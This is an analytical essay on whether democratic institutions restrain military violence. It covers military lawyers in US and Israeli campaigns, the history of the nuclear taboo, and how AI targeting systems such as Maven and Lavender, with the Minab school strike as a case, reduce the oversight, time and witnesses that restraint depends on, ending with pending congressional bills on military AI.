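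The campaign partly supports Kennedy and Jones, because a legal opinion helped officers carry out strikes that many experts call murder. But Hegseth called military lawyers roadblocks, which he would have had no reason to do if they only made force easier to use. Meagher knew of the harm beforehand and had a reason to object, but he couldn't stop it because the government could overrule him and find other lawyers who agreed with it.

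### Israel's Military Advocate General

Israel's Military Advocate General has more formal power than an American judge advocate. She doesn't take orders from the army's commanders on legal questions. Her office advises the army on which attacks are lawful, and she decides whether to prosecute soldiers. These two jobs can conflict, because she may have to investigate a strike that her own office approved.

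Israeli military lawyers did not keep the number of deaths in Gaza low. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that on 7 October 2023 the Israeli army let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, many more than it had usually allowed in earlier wars. In November 2025 Reuters reported that, according to American intelligence from 2024, Israeli military lawyers had warned of evidence that could support war crimes charges over the campaign, which continued despite their warnings.

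Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, Israel's military advocate general from 2021, tried to enforce the law for at least one Palestinian prisoner. In July 2024 military police detained reservists suspected of severely abusing him at Sde Teiman, a detention camp in southern Israel. Far-right protesters, including members of parliament, broke into two bases in support of the soldiers. A television channel then broadcast leaked security camera footage. In February 2025 her office charged five reservists.

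She resigned on 31 October 2025 and admitted that she had approved the leak to counter what she called false propaganda against military prosecutors. Police arrested her days later on suspicion of offences including obstruction of justice. Her opponents had a legitimate complaint, because a prosecutor shouldn't secretly release evidence and then let others search for the source. But government ministers had attacked the investigation long before they knew who was behind the leak. Her successor dropped the charges against the reservists in March 2026.

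### Is this restraint democratic?

Conscience, professional codes and treaties can all exist without democratic institutions, and armies in autocracies have rules too. Russia's criminal code protects a soldier who refuses a plainly illegal order and holds him liable for a crime he commits by obeying one, but Russian soldiers still killed civilians in Bucha. Every state, democratic or not, has joined the Geneva Conventions. In the 2025 survey, more American troops named international law than American law as their standard for recognising an illegal order.

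Some people in dictatorships do refuse. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion let his older men opt out before they massacred the Jews of Józefów in Poland. About a dozen of nearly 500 stepped forward at once, and the others killed around 1,500 people. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army sent his troops under another commander and imprisoned him.

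Elected leaders can also replace officers who object. At least 20 senior military and civilian leaders have left or lost their posts since Hegseth took over, according to *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired* (CBS News). Cook (2026) reported in *Hegseth fires top military planner* that he removed the Pentagon's top military planner in October 2026 and wants to cut the number of generals and admirals by a fifth. Most of these departures had nothing to do with unlawful orders, but the officers who remain can see how little protection they have. When six Democratic members of Congress reminded troops in November 2025 that they could refuse illegal orders, President Trump accused them of sedition, and the Pentagon tried to reduce the retired rank of one of them, Senator Mark Kelly.

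There is a good democratic reason to let presidents choose their generals. The political scientist Peter Feaver argues that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong" about military policy, because officers who could block a bad war could also block a good peace agreement. An army that ignored elections whenever it disapproved of the result would endanger outsiders too. But this doesn't justify obeying a criminal order. When Congress has banned torture, an officer who refuses a president's order to torture a prisoner is obeying the legislature, which is a fairly strong form of democratic restraint.

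Democracy also changes what happens after someone objects. Xu's own explanation became widely known only in 2025, when someone leaked a video of his trial. NBC News reported Meagher's objection less than three months after the first boat strike. That gave Congress and the public a chance to act on the objection during the campaign, though so far they haven't stopped the strikes.

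## Does the non-use of nuclear weapons show democratic restraint?

American forces kept attacking boats in the Caribbean despite a senior lawyer's objection, but no American president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The early nuclear age is the closest precedent for a democracy with overwhelming power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and it kept a large lead for years afterwards.

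The earliest evidence counts against democratic restraint. In August 1945 American bombers destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people, most of them civilians. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald (1999) describes the choice as almost a non-decision, because officials had long assumed they would use the bomb as soon as it was ready. In a poll that November, 54 percent of Americans supported dropping both bombs, and another 23 percent wished Truman had quickly used many more before Japan could surrender, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

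On 10 August 1945, Truman forbade the armed forces to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman couldn't bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people, including "all those kids". No court or legislature had required this order. Truman later did not use the bomb when the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on eastern Europe or when it blockaded West Berlin.

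### The evidence for a taboo

Nina Tannenwald thinks a nuclear taboo gradually took hold after 1945. In her 2007 book, *The Nuclear Taboo*, she points out that deterrence can't explain why nuclear states held back against countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. She searched American records for signs that officials considered a norm against using nuclear weapons. Officials might follow such a norm because they thought using the weapons was wrong, or only because they feared the reaction of people who did.

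She found both in the Korean War. When China entered the war in late 1950 and threatened the American-led army with disaster, Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under "active consideration". The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington in alarm. American diplomats warned that Asians would accuse the United States of using a weapon on them that it wouldn't use on Europeans. Truman later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

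Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, wanted nuclear weapons treated like any others. He thought they could end the Korean War cheaply, and said that the "tabu" on them would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that they could not yet use an atomic bomb because of world opinion. But that May the National Security Council approved a plan to launch a major attack on China, using nuclear weapons, if the peace talks failed. China agreed to acceptable terms within weeks. Tannenwald concedes that luck played a part, and argues only that the taboo prevented a casual decision and so gained time.

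By the Vietnam War, several senior officials had come to think that using nuclear weapons was simply wrong. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use them first, although official policy relied on the threat to do so. Yet during the Berlin crisis of 1961, according to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), advisers gave Kennedy a plan for four phases of escalation that ended in general nuclear war.

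Richard Nixon had fewer scruples than McNamara. In 1969 his staff prepared Operation Duck Hook, a huge attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on its supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after mass protests that October. His chief of staff apparently opposed using nuclear weapons mainly because it might lose Nixon the 1972 election. Tannenwald sees little reason to doubt that Nixon would have used them if he could have kept it secret, as he did the bombing of Cambodia. The evidence about Duck Hook's nuclear part is disputed, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's adviser, denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a crisis. But if Tannenwald's account is right, Duck Hook is a good example of democratic restraint, because protesters and a coming election deterred a president who had no moral objection.

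In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied ships carried nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons to the region, but top officials hardly discussed using them. President George H. W. Bush had decided beforehand not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. His chief of staff reportedly replied "we just don't do things like that" when asked about small nuclear weapons.

The taboo protected outsiders only from nuclear weapons. American bombers destroyed most of North Korea's large cities with conventional bombs. In the Gulf War, the coalition wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians died afterwards from disease and shortages of food, water and medical care. Tannenwald thinks the taboo may even make such destruction easier to accept, because people compare it with nuclear attacks.

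### Other reasons not to use the bomb

The American nuclear monopoly was less overwhelming than it sounds. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen bombs. In 1949 a military committee concluded that even an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun western Europe in response. But by Tannenwald's figures, the stockpile grew from 250 bombs that year to 1,187 in 1953.

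Nuclear weapons are also of little use against many targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top commanders, thought Korea offered few good ones, but General James Gavin complained that there had been plenty for anyone with "the moral courage" to attack them. Tannenwald notes that officers tended to find suitable targets only if they wanted to use the bomb, so moral attitudes may have influenced the military advice. But the military argument against using nuclear weapons was strong in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition could win without them, and General Colin Powell, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his memoirs that seriously damaging a single Iraqi division in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

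Leaders may have feared retaliation even when the enemy had no bomb. During the Vietnam War, US leaders worried that using nuclear weapons would bring in China, and perhaps eventually the Soviet Union. They may also have feared setting a precedent. The United States has large cities and the world's strongest conventional forces, so it has a selfish reason to keep nuclear weapons out of other countries' wars. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), gives such self-interest much more weight and prefers to call non-use a tradition.

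These explanations can all be partly true, but most of them would apply to a dictator as well.

| Reason for restraint | Fits well | Fits badly | Would it restrain a dictator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few bombs | The monopoly, 1945–49 | Vietnam and the Gulf War | Yes |
| Little military use | Gulf War | Plans to attack China in 1953, which the Joint Chiefs thought nuclear weapons would help | Yes |
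| Retaliation or a wider war | Crises with the Soviet Union from the late 1950s | Gulf War | Yes |
| Setting a precedent | Gulf War | Korea, where officials rarely mentioned it | Yes |
| The leader thinks it wrong | Truman after Nagasaki; Johnson's advisers | Eisenhower and Nixon | Only if he shares the belief |
| The leader fears public anger | Nixon in 1969 | Hiroshima | Much less at home, though he may care about foreign opinion |

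### Attacking before the lead disappears

A state with a temporary lead may be tempted to start a war while it can still win easily. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg used declassified records to show that American officials took this idea of preventive war surprisingly seriously as the Soviet Union built up its nuclear forces.

Suppose officials expect a 50 percent chance of war within ten years. Fighting now would kill 1 million of their own citizens, but fighting later would kill 20 million, because the rival would have more bombs. Either war would kill 30 million foreigners. Waiting would kill an average of 10 million citizens, so a government that counts only its own people should attack. If it also counts foreigners, it should wait, because attacking would kill 31 million people and waiting would kill an average of 25 million.

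In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to force the Soviet Union to cooperate for peace. The government disowned the speech, and days later the air force suspended the head of its war college for advocating an attack. Truman told the country in a broadcast that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". NSC 68, a secret policy paper from that spring, had also rejected a surprise attack, arguing that many Americans would find it repugnant, but also that it would probably not make the Soviet government surrender.

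In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that if the arms race went on indefinitely, they might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that starting such a war would violate "every principle upon which our nation has been founded". By the end of the year official policy ruled out starting one.

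Truman and Ridgway both appealed to the kind of country the United States was, and Ridgway did so in an internal memorandum that was not meant for the public. The historian Gentile writes that advocates of preventive war were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against a powerful American ideal. This is probably the best evidence that democratic values restrained the United States during its nuclear lead. But officials never had to choose between those values and an easy victory, because they expected a terrible war in Europe. In 2003, when it expected to win quickly, the United States invaded Iraq largely to remove a supposed future threat.

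### What the public would accept

The 1945 poll and the protests of 1969 suggest that Americans' attitudes had changed. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used a survey experiment to test how firm the new attitude was. Respondents read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The president could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians.

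The researchers varied how likely each attack was to succeed. When both had a 90 percent chance, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear attack. Support for it rose when the conventional attack's chance fell to 70 percent, and reached about half at 45 percent. Press and colleagues conclude that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness. Most opponents of the nuclear attack seemed to fear a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies.

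Both attacks had the same civilian death toll, so the preference for conventional missiles must have come from something about the weapon rather than a wish to spare more Syrians. That preference weakened as the nuclear option became more useful, so a president could expect the most opposition when he had the least reason to use a nuclear weapon. The later experiment with the Iranian city of Mashhad supported the same conclusion.

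Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such surveys use invented stories with no real political stakes. The al-Qaeda story is also an extreme case, since a failed attack might lead to a nuclear explosion in an American city. Someone who accepts a nuclear strike in that case might still protest against one in Vietnam. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of experiments with versions of the Iran story and concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on the context and the individual.

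The experiments and Tannenwald's history can both be right, because she studied officials and the experiments tested the public. Officials may hold the taboo more firmly than voters do. A president may also refrain from using nuclear weapons because he expects voters to be angry, even if he is wrong about them. That restraint could fade if surveys showed him his mistake.

Allied publics may not be much stricter than a country's own public. In survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, people supported nuclear use about as much when an allied or partner country did it as when their own country did. Between 37 and 54 percent supported it even when the attacker was foreign, although none of the targets had nuclear weapons. Attlee helped to restrain Truman in 1950, but a future ally's voters might not ask their leader to intervene in the same way.

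### Did it take a democracy?

The Soviet Union lost its war in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons. China fought a costly war with Vietnam in 1979, when it had nuclear weapons and Vietnam did not, and didn't use them either. In autumn 2022 Russia made nuclear threats as its army retreated in Ukraine, but did not carry them out. So non-use alone can't show that democracy was the cause. Formal promises don't favour democracies either. China has promised since its first test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States has always refused to promise this. (The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982, when its alliance still had plans for early nuclear strikes in Europe.)

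The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not use it to conquer anyone. No dictatorship has ever had one, and it is hard to be confident that Hitler or Stalin would have shown the same restraint. This is a serious point in favour of a democratic lead, but it rests on a single case, and the United States began that period by destroying two cities with nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald acknowledges that a norm's influence may be easy to find in an open democracy, and that the taboo needs testing in countries whose leaders worry less about public opposition. Her *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?* (2021) finds the taboo weak in Pakistan and at risk in India, which has held competitive elections for most of its history. This makes a simple link between elections and the taboo doubtful.

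Better evidence would come from comparing how democracies and dictatorships made similar decisions. Historians would need to know whether anyone in Moscow proposed using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, and why the others refused. If they refused because they thought the weapons would be useless, the case wouldn't be evidence about norms. It would show that a taboo can restrain leaders who never face an election if they thought using the weapons was unthinkable. If they feared only what foreigners would do, while American leaders in similar wars also feared voters and the press, democracy would have added a restraint. Duck Hook is the kind of evidence that would support this last conclusion, but one disputed episode isn't enough.

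Democracy may have done more to create the nuclear taboo than to enforce it. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald credits both a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons and Cold War power politics. Citizens of democracies could join that movement, march and publish freely. But the Soviet government, which would never have allowed such protests against its own weapons, also campaigned to have the bomb treated as uniquely evil, because the United States had more nuclear weapons. Dulles complained that the campaign had worked. A dominant power would have no rival of that size to campaign against it.

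Many of the people who marched against nuclear weapons were also afraid for themselves. In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests contaminated the milk that American children drank, and a nuclear war could have killed the protesters' families. Kant relied on a similar motive when he argued that citizens would hesitate to start a war because they would suffer its hardships. An AI system used only against people abroad would give citizens much less reason to fear for themselves.

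### A taboo on the worst uses of AI

Amodei hopes for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, such as some large-scale surveillance and offensive uses of autonomous weapons. The nuclear taboo shows that such a norm can develop within about 20 years, even against the wishes of a government with the most advanced weapons. But the nuclear taboo had advantages that an AI norm would lack.

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described several unusual weapons to State Department planners. One would have used a nuclear explosion but had only conventional effects on the target, and another would have exploded inside the United States. The planners rejected them all, and Cohen realised that they cared whether a nuclear device exploded, however little damage it did. The use of AI has no threshold that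 clear. The same software can sort a hospital's records or a list of people to kill, and officials can keep arguing over when surveillance becomes "large-scale".

A state can also use AI in small amounts. If it killed 27 people a day with drones, it would kill nearly 100,000 in ten years, but it might never carry out a single attack that shocked the world as Hiroshima did. Each strike would resemble the one before, so nobody would have an obvious moment to object. Most people might not know about the strikes. Nixon hid more than a year of conventional bombing in Cambodia, though he could not have hidden a nuclear explosion in Vietnam.

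A government would also give up more by keeping a taboo on AI. Bush gave up very little when he ruled out nuclear weapons in 1991, because he had other ways to win. A government that gave up AI surveillance abroad would lose information every day, and its intelligence agencies would keep asking to resume the surveillance. Foreign disapproval might not be enough to make the government refuse. Dulles took world opinion seriously partly because the United States needed allies against the Soviet Union, and a dominant power would need allies less.

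Some acts on Amodei's list are easier to define than others. A ban on attacks by weapons that choose and kill people without any human decision would be fairly clear. It would still be difficult to enforce, because inspectors can find traces of nerve gas in the soil, but they can't tell from a crater whether a person or a machine chose the target.

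## What happens to these restraints when the military uses AI?

In many recent American strikes, software searched the intelligence and proposed targets, and a person approved the attack. A human stays formally responsible under this arrangement, but it could still weaken each of the three conditions for restraint. Fewer people handle each target, so fewer can notice a mistake. Using machines puts fewer of the attacker's soldiers in danger, so voters have less reason to object. Anyone who has doubts gets less time to act on them.

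### How a detection becomes a strike

The *Maven Smart System*, made by the company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI-enabled software for finding targets and moving them towards a strike decision. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. Maven now combines more than 150 sources of data, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises an investigation by Bloomberg. A target goes through roughly these steps:

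1. Satellites, drones, intercepted messages and databases of known enemy sites supply the data.
2. Software marks objects such as vehicles in the images and picks out other points of interest.
3. The system moves a possible target into a queue for military staff to consider.
4. AI tools help to rank the targets and choose a weapon for each.
5. Staff review the proposal, a commander approves or rejects it, and a crew carries out the strike.

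The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said this used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut hours of work to minutes.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. In June, a Pentagon official said in a sworn statement, made in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, that a government version of its chatbot, Grok, had contributed to work in Maven that the military used to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is 500 targets a day, half the rate in the Just Security report, so the two figures may count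 different things. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in 40 days, or 425 a day.

None of these totals measures how long anyone spent checking a target. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but 50 people working 12 hours each would have 36 minutes. Planners may also have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war.

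Accuracy is just as hard to judge from public figures. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but recognising a tank is much easier than working out whether the people in a building are soldiers.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in Syria in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle,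 but nobody found out who was in it before the attack.

### Fewer people and less time

Choosing a target traditionally involved a long chain of intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. A 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that an army corps using Maven software in exercises came close to the targeting performance of a unit in the 2003 Iraq war, with about 20 people where that unit had used about 2,000.

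That saves a lot of work, but it also removes potential witnesses. Suppose each person who handles an unlawful strike has a 2 percent chance of objecting or telling someone outside. If 50 people handle it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If five people handle it, the chance is 10 percent.

The people who remain may trust the software too much, a tendency called *automation bias*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Training can also reduce the bias. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little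 about AI were the most likely to defer to it too much, and people who knew more were less likely to.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". That may be accurate, but the Pentagon's rules don't specify how involved a human must be in those decisions. A 2023 directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" without saying what is appropriate. The researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. Someone who clicks the button every few minutes may lack both the information and the time to disagree.

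The law of war requires only feasible precautions, so urgency can sometimes excuse a quick decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army can't use this excuse if it created the time pressure by adopting a faster method of attack. This seems right for targets that planners choose before a war they are free to postpone, but less so for a missile launcher that is about to fire.

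These changes are small compared with what people expect from more capable systems.

| Condition | Evidence by late 2026 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Someone learns of the harm | Small teams do work that once needed many specialists | AI runs whole campaigns, and only a few leaders know what it is doing |
| They have a reason to object | Missiles and drones keep most of the attacker's soldiers out of danger, mostly without help from AI | Robots replace the remaining soldiers, so wars cost voters even less |
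| They can stop it | Some reviews take minutes instead of hours | Machines fight too fast for anyone to intervene, and obey orders that soldiers would refuse |

The Iran war shows what can happen when people are still in charge and use AI to work faster. The predictions are plausible, but the war is not evidence for most of them.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the time at around 10:45. A Reuters analysis found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, and of at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the weapons were guided and accurate,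 and had not gone astray.

Sources disagree about how many people died. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers, while Military Times gives a total of at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Somebody may have confused the total with the number of children. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that the local prosecutor gave a final count of 156 in April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Bloomberg reported similar figures of more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) says its reporters couldn't check the toll at the site because foreign media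 need the Iranian authorities' permission to report there.

The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. A commercial image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The New York Times reported, according to NDTV, that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that didn't show the school. Age alone can't explain this, since the 2018 commercial image was older and showed the playground markings.

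So people inside the American government knew that the site had changed, but they weren't the people deciding whether to attack it. A specialist in civilian harm might have made the connection, but none reviewed the site, and the rules didn't require it. By then, Hegseth had cut most of the staff who did such work.

Accounts of what went wrong in the final review differ. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that people had repeatedly ignored these for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. In Bloomberg's account, the warning they expected never came. Both accounts could be true if the software warned that the file was old but didn't point out the playground. The difference matters for preventing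 another such strike, because better software would help with missing warnings but might do nothing to stop people from ignoring the ones they get.

Nobody has publicly established that an AI error caused the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) stresses that the reporting doesn't show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. The wrong label came from a database that people had failed to update. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The best-supported criticism of AI is therefore that it helped the military act quickly on bad information. Even this criticism relies on anonymous officials' descriptions of an investigation that the Pentagon hasn't published.

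Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk of its own, and in July he said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. The mission's report isn't binding.

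The military's own investigation has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the congressional elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officially, the investigation was still under way. The elections took place on 3 November, and the Pentagon had not released the report by early December.

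The Pentagon treated American families differently. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike. In mid-November a general briefed at least three of their families on the army's investigation, and one relative said her briefing lasted about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The briefings frustrated the relatives, and the army hasn't published that report either. But the relatives could question a general in person, while the parents in Minab haven't even received an admission that American missiles killed their children.

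### Israel's Lavender system

The military's error in Minab was about a building, while Lavender, a system that the Israeli army has used in Gaza, assesses people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* for an investigation published in April 2024 that Lavender had scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and had marked up to 37,000 as suspects early in the war. The army knew from checking a sample that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to make sure it was a man.

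The Israeli army replied that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

This dispute is partly over terminology, since a database that combines many sources could also produce a score. The important disagreement is over whether analysts really examined each person. The officers had direct knowledge and little to gain by admitting to careless work, but they were anonymous and may have seen only part of the process. The army could settle this by publishing how often its analysts rejected a name.

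If the officers are right, Lavender is a clearer example of automation bias than Minab. A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 means about 3,700 people were wrongly marked as militants, although the army didn't attack everyone on the list. People still made the most lethal decisions. The same officers said commanders allowed soldiers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant. At the Lantos Commission hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made the general point that if commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within the limits they set.

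### The bills in Congress

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills on military AI. Just Security compares them in detail.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main purpose | Protection for civilians abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Testing and certifying autonomous weapons | Matches the level of human judgment to the risk to life |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Making a named commander accountable for attacks | Tests with civilians realistically present; operators must check that outputs comply with international law |
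| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Banning AI from launching nuclear weapons, monitoring people in the United States, and killing without human judgment | The first and third bans, though the defence secretary can waive the third |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Oversight and audits of high-risk uses | Extra human review of uncertain outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Keeping operators in control | Records of targeting decisions; a permanent civilian-harm office in the Pentagon |
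| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Studying how AI affects the people who use it | Only indirect |

The surveillance ban follows the pattern of American constitutional law and protects only people in the United States. The rules on lethal force could protect anyone, but most of them concern weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The Tomahawks that hit Minab were not weapons of that kind, and a human approved the strike.

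Congress usually passes such rules as part of the annual defence act. The Senate's version for 2027 draws on most or all of these bills and covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the use of force, understand the situation and comply with American and international law. The Pentagon would have to train operators to question the software, test systems in realistic conditions and record failures. The Senate also adopted Slotkin's three bans but left out the waiver.

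The House's version would make the Pentagon extend its 2023 directive to AI that helps with planning, developing targets or recommending attacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". The directive would then cover software like Maven even when a human fires the weapon. The House bill would also require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's version contains similar language. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as ongoing.

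The act is not yet final, and the negotiators could drop any of these provisions. On 2 December the two chambers were still negotiating, and their leaders were reportedly considering combining the act with a government funding bill, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

Even the strongest provisions might not have saved the school. The commander who approved the strike could have stopped it, so the strike wouldn't have obviously broken the rule on human control. A rule requiring someone to check recent images for signs of civilians before every planned strike would have been much more likely to prevent it. But none of the Senate bills systematically requires civilian harm assessments for AI systems or investigations of AI's part in civilian deaths, and none limits the pace of attacks. American rules on exporting military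 AI are also unclear, so a friendly dictator might get the software without any of the safeguards.

Voters and legislators can't yet find out how often AI contributes to such deaths. The Pentagon has to report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but it doesn't have to say whether AI was involved. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding AI's involvement to the report. This modest change would give Congress information that currently comes mostly from leaks.

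### Could AI make strikes more careful?

People also kill civilians by mistake, often because they are tired, frightened or in a hurry. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, as if to attack, while the ship's computer showed it climbing. The passengers might have survived if the crew had trusted the computer more. The navy's investigators discovered the mistake because the system had recorded its data, which supports the argument that AI could keep a fuller account of each decision than people do.

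Software could also have identified the school in Minab. Feldstein told the Lantos Commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. A program could have compared old and new pictures of every site on the target list and marked those with new walls or a playground. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly developed tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. If these tools work, a military that uses AI to check its targets may make fewer mistakes than one that doesn't use AI.

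There is little public evidence that AI has reduced civilian deaths. Shabibi writes that there is none for Project Maven, and reports that deaths rose after the military introduced it. This doesn't prove that Maven caused any of the deaths, because the amount and kind of fighting also changed. Under Slotkin's bill, the defence secretary could waive the ban only after showing that an autonomous weapon makes no more errors than trained people do. The military would need to collect the same data for decision-support software, and Feldstein questioned whether it is doing so.

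A lower error rate may also not mean fewer mistakes. If a military carries out 100 strikes a day and 4 percent hit the wrong target, it makes four mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but allows 1,000 strikes a day, the military makes 20. The total over the whole war could still fall if the faster campaign ended it much sooner.

The most ambitious proposal is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed what he called an *ethical governor*, a program that would block an attack if it broke rules of war written into the software. He argued that a robot could behave better than a soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself and feels no anger. A robot also doesn't risk its career by refusing an order. But he tested the program in simulations, which can't show whether it would recognise a civilian in a real war.

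Someone also has to decide what the machine treats as unlawful. The Pentagon's manual forbids firing on the shipwrecked, so an ethical governor might have blocked the second attack on the two men who survived the first boat strike in the Caribbean. But the administration that ordered the strikes had a legal opinion that the people on the boats were unlawful combatants. It could have had engineers write that opinion into the software, and every drone would have followed it.

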